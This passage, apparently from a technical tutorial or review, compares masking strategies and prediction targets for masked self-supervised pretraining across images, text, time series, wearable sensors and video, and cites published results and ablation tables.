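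Hiding patches in blocks reduces the leak because many of a patch's neighbours are hidden with it. A patch in a 2 by 2 block has only two edges that face other blocks, so the chance of a visible edge neighbour falls to $1 - 0.75^2$, or 44%. The leak column in the table uses this calculation, which assumes that blocks are hidden independently. The other columns give results measured at a masking ratio of 75%. Depth error measures mistakes in estimating each pixel's distance from the camera, and the segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones.

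| Block size in patches | Hidden patches with a visible edge neighbour | k-NN accuracy, 8-layer decoder | k-NN accuracy, 32-layer decoder | Depth error, 8-layer decoder | Segmentation score, 8-layer decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 68% | 35.3% | 55.8% | 0.431 | 35.8 |
| 2 × 2 | 44% | 54.3% | 63.3% | 0.362 | 41.8 |
| 4 × 4 | 23% | 43.3% | 63.5% | 0.373 | 42.7 |

Masking 2 by 2 blocks instead of single patches raised k-NN accuracy by 19 points with MAE's usual eight-layer decoder and by 7.5 points with a 32-layer decoder, so part of the larger gain reflects a weakness in the original decoder. Blocks of 8 by 8 patches gave poor results, which Yang and colleagues attributed to the hidden regions being impossible to predict. At Pixio's resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, an image contains four such blocks, and hiding 75% of them leaves a single quadrant visible.

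The choice between 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 blocks is less certain. When Yang and colleagues lowered the masking ratio to 62.5%, k-NN accuracy was 3.7 points higher with the larger blocks than with the smaller ones when they used the shallow decoder, but 10 points lower when they used the deep one. Such large changes between similar settings suggest that a single comparison can easily mislead. Depth estimation was usually better with the smaller blocks, and segmentation was often better with the larger ones. Yang and colleagues think the model learns fine spatial detail from filling small gaps and broader context from filling large ones. They used 4 by 4 blocks for their largest model.

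Mixing masks to get both benefits didn't work in these experiments. Drawing the masking ratio for each image from 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% brought no clear improvement, and varying the block size between batches did worse than keeping one size throughout.

### Ratios for text

Words are less redundant than patches, and BERT's 15% masking rate became a convention because researchers believed that hiding more would leave too little context. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested that belief in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* For a model the size of BERT-large, masking 40% gave better fine-tuned results than 15% on GLUE and on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage. Even at 80%, the model kept about 95% of its fine-tuned performance. Smaller models did best at lower rates.

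Wettig and colleagues explain the result by separating two quantities that normally change together. The corruption rate is the share of tokens missing from the input, and the prediction rate is the share that contributes to the loss. In a sequence of 512 tokens, raising the masking ratio from 15% to 40% cuts the visible context from 435 tokens to 307, which makes each prediction harder. It also increases the number of predictions from 77 to 205, so each sequence provides more training signal.

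A program can lower the prediction rate without changing the corruption rate by hiding 40% of the tokens and computing the loss on only half of them. It can raise the prediction rate alone by running copies of the same sequence with different tokens hidden in each. Wettig and colleagues found that more corruption hurts and more prediction helps, so the best ratio balances the two effects. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that computing the loss on only some of the hidden patches in images to save time consistently worsened results on downstream tasks.

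The largest recent comparison is by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They pretrained encoders of three sizes at four masking ratios, each on 100 billion tokens of English web text. They fine-tuned every encoder on twelve datasets, with six learning rates and five random seeds. The table gives the average scores for question answering and retrieval, where the differences were largest.

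| Task and model size | 20% hidden | 30% hidden | 40% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, 210 million parameters | 51.7 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| Question answering, 610 million | 65.0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Question answering, 1 billion | 68.4 | 62.0 | 70.3 | 69.6 |
| Retrieval, 210 million | 74.7 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Retrieval, 610 million | 77.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
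| Retrieval, 1 billion | 79.2 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 82.0 |

Retrieval improved as the masking ratio increased at every model size. Question answering was best at 20% in the two smaller models and at 40% in the largest. For sentence classification and word labelling, average scores at a given model size differed by at most 1.3 points across ratios. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues conclude that no single ratio is best and use 40% as a compromise in their later experiments.

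The drop at 30% in the two larger models could come from an unlucky pretraining run as easily as from the masking ratio. The paper describes a U-shaped curve, with better results at both low and high ratios, but it covers only one pretrained model per setting. The two models that dropped at 30% were also the weakest or tied for weakest of their size at classifying sentences and labelling words. The error bars don't rule out a bad run, because they cover only the random seeds of fine-tuning. The study also tested no ratio below 20%, so its results don't show whether BERT's 15% would have suited the smallest model better.

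The masking ratio matters less for an encoder that is first trained on next-token prediction. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained on next-token prediction for 40,000 steps and then on masked prediction for 2,000, scores varied less across the four ratios than when they used masked prediction throughout.

### Whole words and spans

Some masked tokens in text are also easy to predict, because many tokens are only parts of words. If a tokeniser splits "electrocardiogram" into "electro", "cardio" and "gram", a network can restore "cardio" from the other two parts and ignore the rest of the sentence. When each token is masked independently with a probability of 15%, both other parts remain visible 72% of the time. Whole-word masking prevents this by hiding all the parts of a word together. In 2019 Google released a version of BERT's large model trained this way, which scored 92.8 on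 SQuAD, compared with 91.0 for the original.

Span masking hides runs of adjacent words, so that the hidden words can't serve as clues to each other. In "she flew to New York", for example, it might hide both "New" and "York". In *SpanBERT* (2019), Joshi, Chen and colleagues hid random runs of whole words, averaging 3.8 words each, until they had covered 15% of the text. This worked better than the alternatives they tested on most tasks, but not on working out which phrases refer to the same person or thing.

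The benefit of masking spans depends on the masking ratio. Wettig and colleagues found that single-token masking works best at a higher ratio than span masking. This is consistent with how often random masking hides neighbouring tokens. At a 40% ratio, it hides all of three neighbouring parts of a word 6.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% at 15%. A lower ratio is therefore worth testing when switching from random tokens to spans.

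### Time series and wearable sensors

MOMENT hides 30% of patches, and each patch holds eight readings, so its gaps are longer than if it hid 30% of single readings. A hidden run averages 1.4 patches, or about 11 readings. How hard that gap is to fill depends on how fast the series changes. A gap of 11 readings would remove nearly half a cycle of the sine wave above, but only a small part of a night's slow fall in skin temperature recorded once a minute.

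One way to cover both cases is to vary the gaps during training. In *Scale-Aware Pretraining of Time Series Foundation Models via Multi-Patch Token Alignment*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) mask between 15% and 50% of patches, hiding either scattered patches or one unbroken stretch with equal probability. At a ratio of 30%, a series of 40 patches has either many short gaps or a single gap of 12 patches. The researchers did not tune these settings, so the ranges are a reasonable starting point but have not been shown to be optimal.

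*Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* compares seven masking ratios for Google's wearable model, LSM. Each input covers five hours of 26 signals, and each patch covers ten minutes of five signals. The table gives the model's errors when it fills in an hour in which every signal is missing, and when it forecasts the next hour. Absolute errors are in standard deviations, and squared errors are in squared standard deviations.

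| Mask ratio in pretraining | Filling a 60-minute gap: absolute error | Filling a 60-minute gap: squared error | Forecasting 60 minutes: absolute error | Forecasting 60 minutes: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
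| 90% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

LSM masks 80% of the input during pretraining, the ratio with the lowest errors, but the evidence for this choice is weak. Forecasting barely depends on the ratio, and the error in filling gaps is only 0.01 lower at 80% than at 50%. The gap-filling error also doubles between 50% and 60% and halves again between 70% and 80%, which is hard to explain by the difficulty of the task. Linear interpolation has a squared error of 0.42 on the same test, lower than the models trained at 60% and 70%, so something probably went wrong in those runs. A practical argument for 80% is that it takes less computation, since the encoder processes 20% of the input instead of 50%.

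The same developers compared mask shapes with the share of hidden data fixed at 80%. Hiding random patches and hiding random time slices across all signals gave identical results, with a squared error of 0.26 for filling the gap. Hiding whole signals for the full five hours gave an error of 0.71. That mask always leaves some signals visible, so the model is never trained to fill a period in which every signal is missing.

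Training with masks that imitate the test did not help either. A model trained to fill one unbroken gap scored 0.48 on gap filling, and a model trained only to forecast scored 0.64 on forecasting, against 0.44 for random patches. But at 80%, these masks hide four of the five hours, whereas the test hides one, so unbroken gaps of a more suitable length might have done better.

### Data that already has gaps

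LSM's developers filled the gaps in wearable records by linear interpolation, so the encoder learned partly from invented readings. Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *LSM-2* with a method they call adaptive and inherited masking. None of their 1.6 million day-long records is complete, and on average 49% of the data is missing.

1. The program cuts each of the 26 signals into 144 patches of ten minutes, which makes 3,744 patches for the day.
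2. It marks the patches that the device failed to record. These marks form the inherited mask.
3. It draws an artificial mask of one of three kinds, with equal chance. The mask covers 80% of all patches at random, every signal in 50% of the ten-minute slots, or 50% of the signals for the whole day. These imitate noisy readings, a device off the wrist and a sensor that has switched itself off.
4. It combines the two masks, so a patch counts as hidden if either mask covers it.
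5. It removes 1,872 of the hidden patches, half the day's total, from the encoder's input. Any other hidden patches stay in the sequence, but an attention mask stops the encoder from using them.
6. The decoder receives the encoder's output, with the same learned mask token at every hidden position, and predicts the readings. The loss counts only readings that the device recorded and the artificial mask hid.

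The fifth step reduces computation while keeping every sequence in a batch the same length, as batch processing requires. MAE keeps the lengths equal by removing the same number of patches from each image, but here the number of missing patches varies from day to day. An attention mask can block any number of patches, but the encoder still processes all 3,744. Since each artificial mask covers at least half the patches, the program can always remove 1,872 hidden patches and block any other hidden ones with the attention mask. This cuts the attention comparisons from 14 million to 3.5 million.

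Suppose 49% of a day is missing and the artificial mask covers half of the time slots. If the two masks are independent, they hide about 2,789 of the day's 3,744 patches. The program removes 1,872 of these, the attention mask blocks the other 917, and the encoder works from the remaining 955. The loss also covers about 955 patches, which are the half of the recorded data that the artificial mask hides. After pretraining, the program applies only the inherited mask, which marks the missing data, and a classifier uses the average representation of the recorded patches.

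Xu and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn. Without the inherited mask, the squared error for filling a 60-minute gap rose from 0.45 to 0.62. When they used only the random mask instead of all three kinds, that error rose to 0.58, while the error on randomly hidden patches fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19. So mixing masks helped here, although it had failed for Pixio. One likely reason is that the tests contain the same kinds of gap as the training mix. That can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier for self-reported anxiety also did better with the mix.

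Xu and colleagues also trained models at different masking ratios and tested them on gaps of fixed sizes. A model trained with 30% of the signals hidden had a squared error of 0.16 when 2 of the 26 signals were missing and 0.63 when 24 were. With 70% hidden during training, the errors were 0.19 and 0.43. The higher ratio therefore made the model slightly less accurate on small gaps but much more accurate on large ones. For randomly hidden patches, ratios from 50% to 80% made almost no difference, and they chose 80% because it required less computation and made the training task harder.

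### Video and guided masks

Video adds redundancy over time, because a patch hidden in one frame may be visible in almost the same form in the next. *VideoMAE*, by Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), therefore hides the same positions in every frame, so that each gap forms a tube through the video, and raises the masking ratio to 90%. Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) also settled on 90% in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*, but found that hiding patches at random across space and time worked better than hiding tubes. Each group's preferred shape scored only about a point higher, so the evidence for the high ratio is stronger than the evidence for either shape.

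Other researchers let a network choose the mask. In *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) noticed that MAE starts to group patches of similar colour and texture very early in training. Their method begins with random masks. After roughly 50 passes through the data, it uses similarities between the encoder's representations to split each image into two groups of patches, usually the main object and the background. It then concentrates the mask on the object. Shin and colleagues argue that random masks waste time on distinctions the network has already learned, and they report faster learning and gains on several downstream tasks.

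Yang and colleagues are more sceptical of guided masks, which they say add complexity and may suit collections like ImageNet, where most photographs have one clear subject, better than images in general. When they tried hiding either the centre of an image or its surroundings, the results were no better than with randomly scattered blocks. A guided mask may be worth testing on photographs of single objects, but random blocks are the safer default.

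### Why losses at different ratios are not comparable

Changing the mask changes the loss even if the predictor stays the same. On the sine wave, filling single missing readings with the average of their neighbours gives a mean squared error of about 0.0006, while filling readings 1 to 11 with a straight line gives 0.55. Both use linear interpolation, but the second error is more than 900 times as large. LSM-2 shows the effect in a trained network. The model pretrained with 90% of its patches hidden has an error of 0.13 when 30% of the test patches are missing and 0.20 when 80% are.

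Even at the same masking ratio, a lower training loss can come with a worse encoder. Kaiming He and colleagues replaced MAE's random mask with a regular grid that keeps one patch in every four, so it also hides 75% of the image. Training loss fell and reconstructions were sharper, but linear-probe accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 66.0%. To compare two masks fairly, a researcher should test both encoders on the same fixed set of masked inputs and then on a downstream task.

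### A procedure for choosing a mask

The test that takes the least compute is to apply the planned mask to a few thousand examples before training any network and fill the gaps with a simple rule, such as a straight line for time series or the average of the nearest visible pixels for images. If the rule recovers most of the hidden values, it is better to hide longer runs or larger blocks before raising the masking ratio.

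Published settings to start from are 75% for images, masked in blocks of 2 by 2 patches, and 20% to 40% for text, with the higher end for larger models and for retrieval. Time series vary too much for one figure, but 30% to 50% with a mixture of short and long gaps is sensible to try first, and 80% is worth testing on records with many related signals. If the model will have to fill real gaps, some of the masks should be shaped like those gaps. The benchmark in *OpenMHC* uses six kinds of mask for wearable data, some of which remove readings during sleep or workouts instead of at random times.

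The next step is to pretrain small models at three or more masking ratios with equal computation, and to repeat at least one setting with a different random seed. Without a repeat, a poor score in a table like LSM's could come from a bad ratio or a bad run. The ratio should be chosen by the models' scores on validation data for the intended task. If two ratios tie and the encoder skips hidden units, the higher one is preferable because it requires less computation per example. For text, the best ratio tends to rise with model size, so a ratio chosen on small models may be too low for the final model.

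A mask is probably too easy if the network's loss drops quickly and then stays close to the loss of a simple rule for filling in the hidden values. Another sign is that reconstructions keep getting sharper while k-NN or linear-probe accuracy does not improve.

If the mask is too hard, the predictions hardly depend on the visible input. For signals scaled to a variance of 1, the squared error stays near 1, which is what a model would get by always predicting the mean. For text, the loss stays near that of predicting words by their overall frequency. A direct check is to give the network the visible patches of one image and score its predictions against the hidden patches of another. If the loss is about the same as with the correct image, the network is not using the context. A bug or a poor learning rate can cause the same symptom, and repeating the check with a much lower masking ratio can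 help separate these causes from a mask that is too hard.

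## Choosing what the model must predict

After choosing which units to mask, the designer must choose what the network predicts about them. For a hidden patch of an image, the target could be its pixel values, a code from a fixed vocabulary, or a vector that another network computes from the patch. This choice affects what the encoder learns, because training favors only information that helps predict the target.

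For text, the usual target is the hidden token itself. The main alternative is to replace some words and train the network to identify which ones differ from the original.

### Replaced tokens

BERT computes its loss on only 15% of its input tokens. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a task that computes the loss on all of them. A small masked language model, the generator, fills each masked position by sampling a token from its predicted probabilities. The main network, the discriminator, takes the filled-in text and predicts the probability that each token matches the original. After pretraining, users discard the generator and fine-tune the discriminator.

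Suppose a program masks "dog" and "hairy" in "my dog is very hairy", and the generator samples "cat" and "hairy". The discriminator reads "my cat is very hairy". The correct answer is "replaced" for "cat" and "original" for the other four words, including "hairy", because a correct guess counts as original. If $D_t$ is the discriminator's probability that token $t$ is original, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\sum_{t\ \text{original}} \log D_t \;-\; \sum_{t\ \text{replaced}} \log(1-D_t)$$

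With $D_t = 0.3$ for "cat" and 0.9 for each of the other four tokens, the loss is 0.36 + 4 × 0.105, or 0.78. Training minimises the generator's masked-prediction loss plus 50 times this one. The two losses differ greatly in scale, since giving both outcomes equal probability yields a loss of 0.69 per token here, while giving every token in BERT's vocabulary equal probability yields 10.3 for the generator.

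No gradient flows from the discriminator to the generator, because sampling a word is not differentiable. The generator therefore learns only to predict masked words. Clark and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to train it to fool the discriminator. Trained this way, the generator had 58% accuracy on masked words, compared with 65% otherwise, and the discriminator did worse on downstream tasks.

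The best generators were a quarter to half the size of the discriminator. The discriminator can learn less from a better generator, and a short calculation suggests why. If the generator matched the true probabilities exactly, a word with true probability $p$ in its context would be original with probability $1 - 0.15(1-p)$. That lies between 0.85 and 1 for every word, so the discriminator would gain little from knowing which words fit. If the generator is too weak, its replacements are too easy to spot.

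To find the source of the gain, Clark and colleagues compared five tasks at equal compute and fine-tuned each network on GLUE.

| Task | Tokens in the loss | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT: predict masked tokens | 15% | 82.2 |
| Predict the originals of replaced tokens | 15% | 82.4 |
| Detect replacements, at the selected positions only | 15% | 82.4 |
| Predict the original of every token | 100% | 84.3 |
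| ELECTRA: detect replacements everywhere | 100% | 85.0 |

Training a model to predict the original of every token gives 2.1 of the 2.8 points by which ELECTRA beats BERT, so most of the gain comes from using all tokens in the loss. The advantage is larger in small models. With 14 million parameters, ELECTRA scored 79.9 and a BERT of the same size scored 75.1. However, ELECTRA's discriminator does not output probabilities for words, so it cannot fill a gap or write text.

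### Pixels, normalised pixels and frequencies

For images, the simplest target is the raw pixel values of each hidden patch. Squared error then gives the most weight to patches with strong contrast. Per-patch normalisation removes this effect by rescaling the target:

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the values in patch $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A window edge in sunlight might give a patch that is half 0.2 and half 0.8, and the same edge in shade a patch that is half 0.1 and half 0.4. Predicting the mean for every pixel gives a mean squared error of 0.09 for the first patch and 0.0225 for the second, so the sunlit edge contributes four times as much to the loss. After normalisation both patches are half −1 and half +1. He and colleagues found that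 normalised targets slightly improved MAE's accuracy. In an almost uniform patch, such as clear sky, however, the division magnifies camera noise to the scale of a real edge.

In *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) hide frequencies instead of patches. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies describe outlines and texture. The researchers remove the frequencies either above or below a cutoff from each image, and train the network to predict the missing ones from the rest.

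After fine-tuning on ImageNet, encoders trained to predict high frequencies scored 82.4%, and those trained to predict low frequencies scored 82.3%. Encoders trained on a mixture of the two tasks scored 83.1%, close to the 82.9% of an MAE trained for the same number of passes. Those trained to rebuild intact images scored only 76.5%. The input contains no mask tokens, so the method also works with convolutional networks.

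### Fixed visual codes

The network that assigns BEiT's codes came from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and Bao and colleagues reused it. OpenAI had trained the network on 250 million images to choose codes from which the pixels could be rebuilt, so two patches are likely to share a code because they look alike, whether or not they belong to the same kind of object.

BEiT works well when fine-tuned but poorly as a frozen encoder. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuned BEiT and MAE encoders of the same size both scored 82.9%. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) tested larger versions with frozen weights, and BEiT scored 40.8% against MAE's 79.4%. BEiT was trained on a larger set of images than MAE, so a lack of data does not explain the gap.

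### Targets from a slowly updated teacher

A latent target is a representation, and the network that computes it can learn alongside the encoder. Most such methods keep two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher. The student sees the visible patches and predicts the teacher's vectors for the hidden ones. Gradients change only the student's weights $\theta_s$. After each step, the teacher's weights $\theta_t$ move slightly towards them:

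$$\theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$$

With $m = 0.999$, the teacher would take about 700 steps to move halfway toward a student whose weights stayed fixed, so the targets change slowly. In most image methods, the teacher receives the whole image. Its attention layers mix information between patches, so the target for a patch showing a window can also include information about the building around it.

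Methods differ in what they do with the teacher's output:

- iBOT passes it through a small extra network, called a head, that turns each vector into probabilities over learned categories. It also trains on DINO's loss, which compares whole views of an image.
- data2vec, a method for speech, images and text, averages the outputs of the teacher's last several layers.
- I-JEPA has no head. It borrows MAE's separate encoder and decoder and predicts the teacher's vectors directly.

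Darcet and colleagues report that I-JEPA is sensitive to its settings. Lowering the minimum size of its hidden blocks from 15% to 12.5% of the image reduced accuracy by 12 points.

Their own method, CAPI, uses clusters as targets. One training step on an image of 196 patches works as follows:

1. The teacher computes a vector for every patch.
2. A program compares each vector with 16,384 learned cluster centres and turns the similarities into probabilities.
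3. The program hides 65% of the patches, and the student's encoder processes the remaining 69.
4. A second network, the predictor, receives seven of the hidden positions and predicts the cluster probabilities at each from the encoder's output.
5. The cross-entropy between the predicted and actual probabilities updates the student, and the teacher follows slowly. The cluster centres have a separate loss.

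The number of clusters matters. In shorter training runs, accuracy on ImageNet was 73.8% with 1,024 clusters and 81.4% with 16,384.

Darcet and colleagues compared frozen encoders with an attentive probe, which learns how to weight the patch vectors before a linear classifier uses their average. The segmentation scores come from a linear classifier on each patch.

| Method | Target | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
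|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | Fixed codes | 40.8% | 8.3 |
| MAE | Pixels | 79.4% | 27.4 |
| I-JEPA | Teacher's vectors | 79.5% | 25.7 |
| data2vec 2.0 | Teacher's vectors | 80.1% | 27.6 |
| iBOT | Teacher's categories, plus DINO's loss | 80.9% | 30.7 |
| CAPI | Teacher's clusters | 82.9% | 34.4 |

All of these encoders have about 300 million parameters except I-JEPA's, which has about twice as many. All were trained on the standard ImageNet dataset except BEiT's, which used a larger version.

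Predicting vectors instead of pixels brought almost no gain here. The choice of latent target matters more. CAPI leads MAE by 3.5 points, though some of that lead comes from its mask and predictor. When Darcet and colleagues kept those but predicted the teacher's vectors directly instead of their cluster assignments, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 79.3%, so the clusters contribute about two points.

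### How latent targets collapse

Write $E$ for the student's encoder, $\bar{E}$ for the teacher and $P$ for the predictor. A typical latent loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \big\lVert P(E(x_V))_i - \bar{E}(x)_i \big\rVert$$

If the encoder outputs the same vector $c$ for every patch of every image, the teacher eventually does so too. The predictor can then reach zero loss by outputting $c$, even though the representations contain no information, a failure researchers call collapse.

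Fixed targets prevent representation collapse, because a network that ignores its input can do no better than predict the average pixel values or the overall code frequencies, which leaves a high loss. The output vectors of a frozen, pretrained encoder prevent it equally well, but they require training that encoder first.

The slowly updated teacher makes collapse less likely, but the collapsed solution still exists and still has zero loss. Gradients do not move the target towards the prediction, so the student can change the target only gradually. Many methods add a second safeguard.

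CAPI balances its clusters with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the probabilities until each patch's probabilities add up to 1 and every cluster has the same total. Suppose four patches have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for cluster A, and the rest for cluster B. After balancing, their probabilities for A are about 0.73, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.31, which add up to 2, half the number of patches. If every patch had the same vector, balancing would spread each one evenly over all 16,384 clusters. The student's loss could not fall below ln 16,384, or about 9.7, so a constant output no longer gives a low loss.

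Darcet and colleagues found a subtler failure, in which the teacher's vectors mostly encode where a patch is. The student knows the position of each gap, so it can predict the target without looking at the image. They prevent this by balancing the clusters separately at each position. Every cluster is then as common in the top left corner as in the centre, so knowing a gap's position doesn't help the student predict its cluster.

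iBOT relies on DINO's loss for stability. When Darcet and colleagues used iBOT's masked loss alone in their own design, accuracy was 11.1%. They attribute this to the head. The student's head trains on the outputs at hidden positions, but the teacher applies its copy to ordinary patches. Their design, with a separate predictor, widens that mismatch, so the result may overstate how badly the loss would do in iBOT itself.

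*CF-JEPA* (Lee and Sim, 2026), a method for time series, combines a slow teacher with two penalties. The first penalizes any dimension of the representation that varies too little between examples, which rules out a constant output. The second penalizes correlation between dimensions, which discourages dimensional collapse, where the representations vary but span only a few dimensions.

A falling loss therefore does not show that training with latent targets is working. A simple check is to compute the standard deviation of each dimension of the representation over a batch of different inputs. If most of the values approach zero, the encoder is collapsing.

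### The case against pixels

Pixel targets cannot collapse, but they may lead the encoder to use its capacity on the wrong features. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that the features that best reconstruct an image are poorly suited to identifying what is in it.

Balestriero and LeCun's argument starts from principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which images vary most, such as a bright top half above a dark bottom half. A linear autoencoder that compresses each image to $K$ numbers reconstructs best by keeping the $K$ patterns with the most variance. To test how useful these patterns are for recognizing objects, they filtered the images of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained a network on the filtered images and their labels. With the top patterns, which explain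 90% of the pixel variance, the network reached 45% accuracy. With the bottom patterns, which explain only 20%, it reached 55%.

The two sets of patterns overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%. The top patterns are less informative but still useful, because 45% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. For images without backgrounds, the patterns that matter for reconstruction also work well for classification, but backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all worsen the mismatch between the two tasks.

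The model also learns high-variance patterns first. In a simple linear model, the gradient for a pattern is proportional to its variance, so a pattern with a hundredth of the variance takes roughly a hundred times as many steps to learn. Balestriero and LeCun observed the same order in nonlinear autoencoders. They use this to explain why MAE needs long training (its accuracy is still rising after 1,600 passes over ImageNet) and why encoders keep improving long after their reconstructions look good.

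Finally, a low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes from ImageNet, one only to reconstruct and the other also to classify. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. This shows that an encoder can hold the useful features with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and that the reconstruction loss does little to favor them. The more accurate encoders had learned from labels, so the experiment does not show that training on pixels alone could find these features.

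All three experiments concern autoencoders that see the whole image. To analyse corrupted inputs, Balestriero and LeCun solved the linear case exactly. With noise of the same strength in every direction, the encoder in effect ranks each pattern by the score

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda+\nu}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the pattern's variance and $\nu$ is the variance of the noise. The score always rises with $\lambda$, so noise cannot change the ranking. Patterns with variances of 9 and 4 score 3 and 2 without noise, and 2.25 and 1.21 when $\nu$ is 7. The encoder keeps the same patterns in both cases. Balestriero and LeCun prove that Gaussian noise of any strength therefore leaves the best linear classifier's predictions unchanged, whatever the task.

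Masking can change the ranking because its effect depends on how the pixels within a patch vary together, which differs between patterns. Balestriero and LeCun calculated this effect on several datasets and found that masking helped on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, but did harm on a set of Arabic digits unless each mask covered a single pixel.

The result about Gaussian noise does not hold for every deep network. Xie and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer to remove Gaussian noise from images, and it scored 82.7% after fine-tuning. The same network scored 76.5% when pretrained to copy intact images and 81.8% when trained from scratch. A convolutional network did not benefit from denoising, scoring 77.5% with it and 78.1% from scratch. These scores do not contradict the theorem, which concerns frozen linear features, because fine-tuning changes the encoder. But they show that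 the theorem is a poor guide to which corruption will help a fine-tuned transformer.

### When reconstruction is the better choice

Joint-embedding methods, which include contrastive learning, train a model to produce matching representations of two altered views of an input, and they need some safeguard against collapse. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares them with reconstruction in a linear model where some components of the data are useful and the others, like the background of a photograph, are irrelevant.

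Take one useful component with variance $s$ and one irrelevant component with variance $g$. The program alters each input by adding random noise, with variance $\theta$ in the useful component and $\alpha^2 g$ in the irrelevant one. The number $\alpha$ measures alignment, meaning how strongly the alterations imitate the irrelevant variation. With unlimited data and room for one component, reconstruction keeps the useful one if

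$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s+\theta}} > \frac{g}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2)\,g}}$$

and joint embedding keeps it if

$$\frac{s}{s+\theta} > \frac{g}{(1+\alpha^2)\,g} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}$$

The size of the irrelevant component affects the first condition but cancels out of the second. Joint embedding favours components that stay stable under the alterations, while reconstruction also favours large ones.

Suppose $s = 4$ and $\theta = 1$. Joint embedding then needs $\alpha$ above 0.5, however large the irrelevant component is. Reconstruction needs no alignment if $g = 1$, because the useful component is already larger, but it needs $\alpha$ above 5.5 if $g = 100$. The two methods need the same alignment when $g = 4$, the variance of the useful component.

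Van Assel and colleagues prove a general version of this rule for many components. Reconstruction is preferable when irrelevant variation is small and little is known about which alterations to use, and joint embedding is preferable when irrelevant variation is large. Labels remove the need for alignment, which more unlabelled data does not, because the same label appears with many different backgrounds and a supervised model learns to ignore the backgrounds.

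They also tested deep networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. They corrupted the images at several levels of severity, pretrained on them and trained linear probes. Besides MAE and DINO, they used BYOL, in which a student predicts a slow teacher's representation of another view.

| Corruption | Method | Accuracy, mildest | Accuracy, most severe | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | MAE | 64.9% | 46.8% | 27.9% |
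| Pixelation | DINO | 68.7% | 60.2% | 12.4% |
| Pixelation | BYOL | 66.7% | 58.7% | 12.0% |
| Gaussian noise | MAE | 61.6% | 44.8% | 27.3% |
| Gaussian noise | DINO | 67.6% | 59.0% | 12.7% |
| Gaussian noise | BYOL | 67.2% | 56.4% | 16.1% |
| Zoom blur | MAE | 64.1% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Zoom blur | DINO | 69.4% | 64.9% | 6.5% |
| Zoom blur | BYOL | 70.1% | 63.8% | 9.0% |

MAE lost about a quarter of its accuracy on average, while DINO and BYOL lost 10% to 12%. The linear model predicts this pattern, but the methods differed in more than their objectives. Each used its own standard alterations, and those for DINO and BYOL include blurring and colour changes, which may have prepared them for some corruptions. BYOL also used a convolutional network, while the others used transformers. Linear probes generally favour joint embedding, though that better explains a lower score for MAE than a steeper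 fall.

Joint embedding improved when its alterations imitated a known nuisance. On small photographs covered in heavy artificial fog, adding fog to the alterations raised the accuracy of one joint-embedding method, VICReg, from 43.5% to 70.9%.

The theorem does not settle whether masked prediction should use latent targets. Its joint embedding compares two views of a whole input, whereas I-JEPA and CAPI predict hidden patches from visible ones. Its reconstruction model also receives the irrelevant variation that it has to reproduce as part of its input. With masking, the visible patches contain only the variation they share with the hidden ones, such as lighting or fog. Noise that is independent in each patch cannot be predicted from other patches, so encoding it does little to help a masked model predict either pixel or latent targets. MAE still lost 27% under Gaussian noise, perhaps because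 noise also obscures the visible patches. A direct test would train the same masked network with pixel and latent targets on data with known amounts of shared and independent noise.

### The case for pixels

Yang and colleagues, who developed Pixio, defend predicting pixels because it involves fewer human decisions about what matters. Labels and captions describe only what people notice and can put into words. Joint embedding needs no labels, but researchers choose how to alter the images. If they shift the colours, training encourages the encoder to discard colour, which a later task may need. With pixel targets, people still choose which photographs to collect, but not which features to emphasise.

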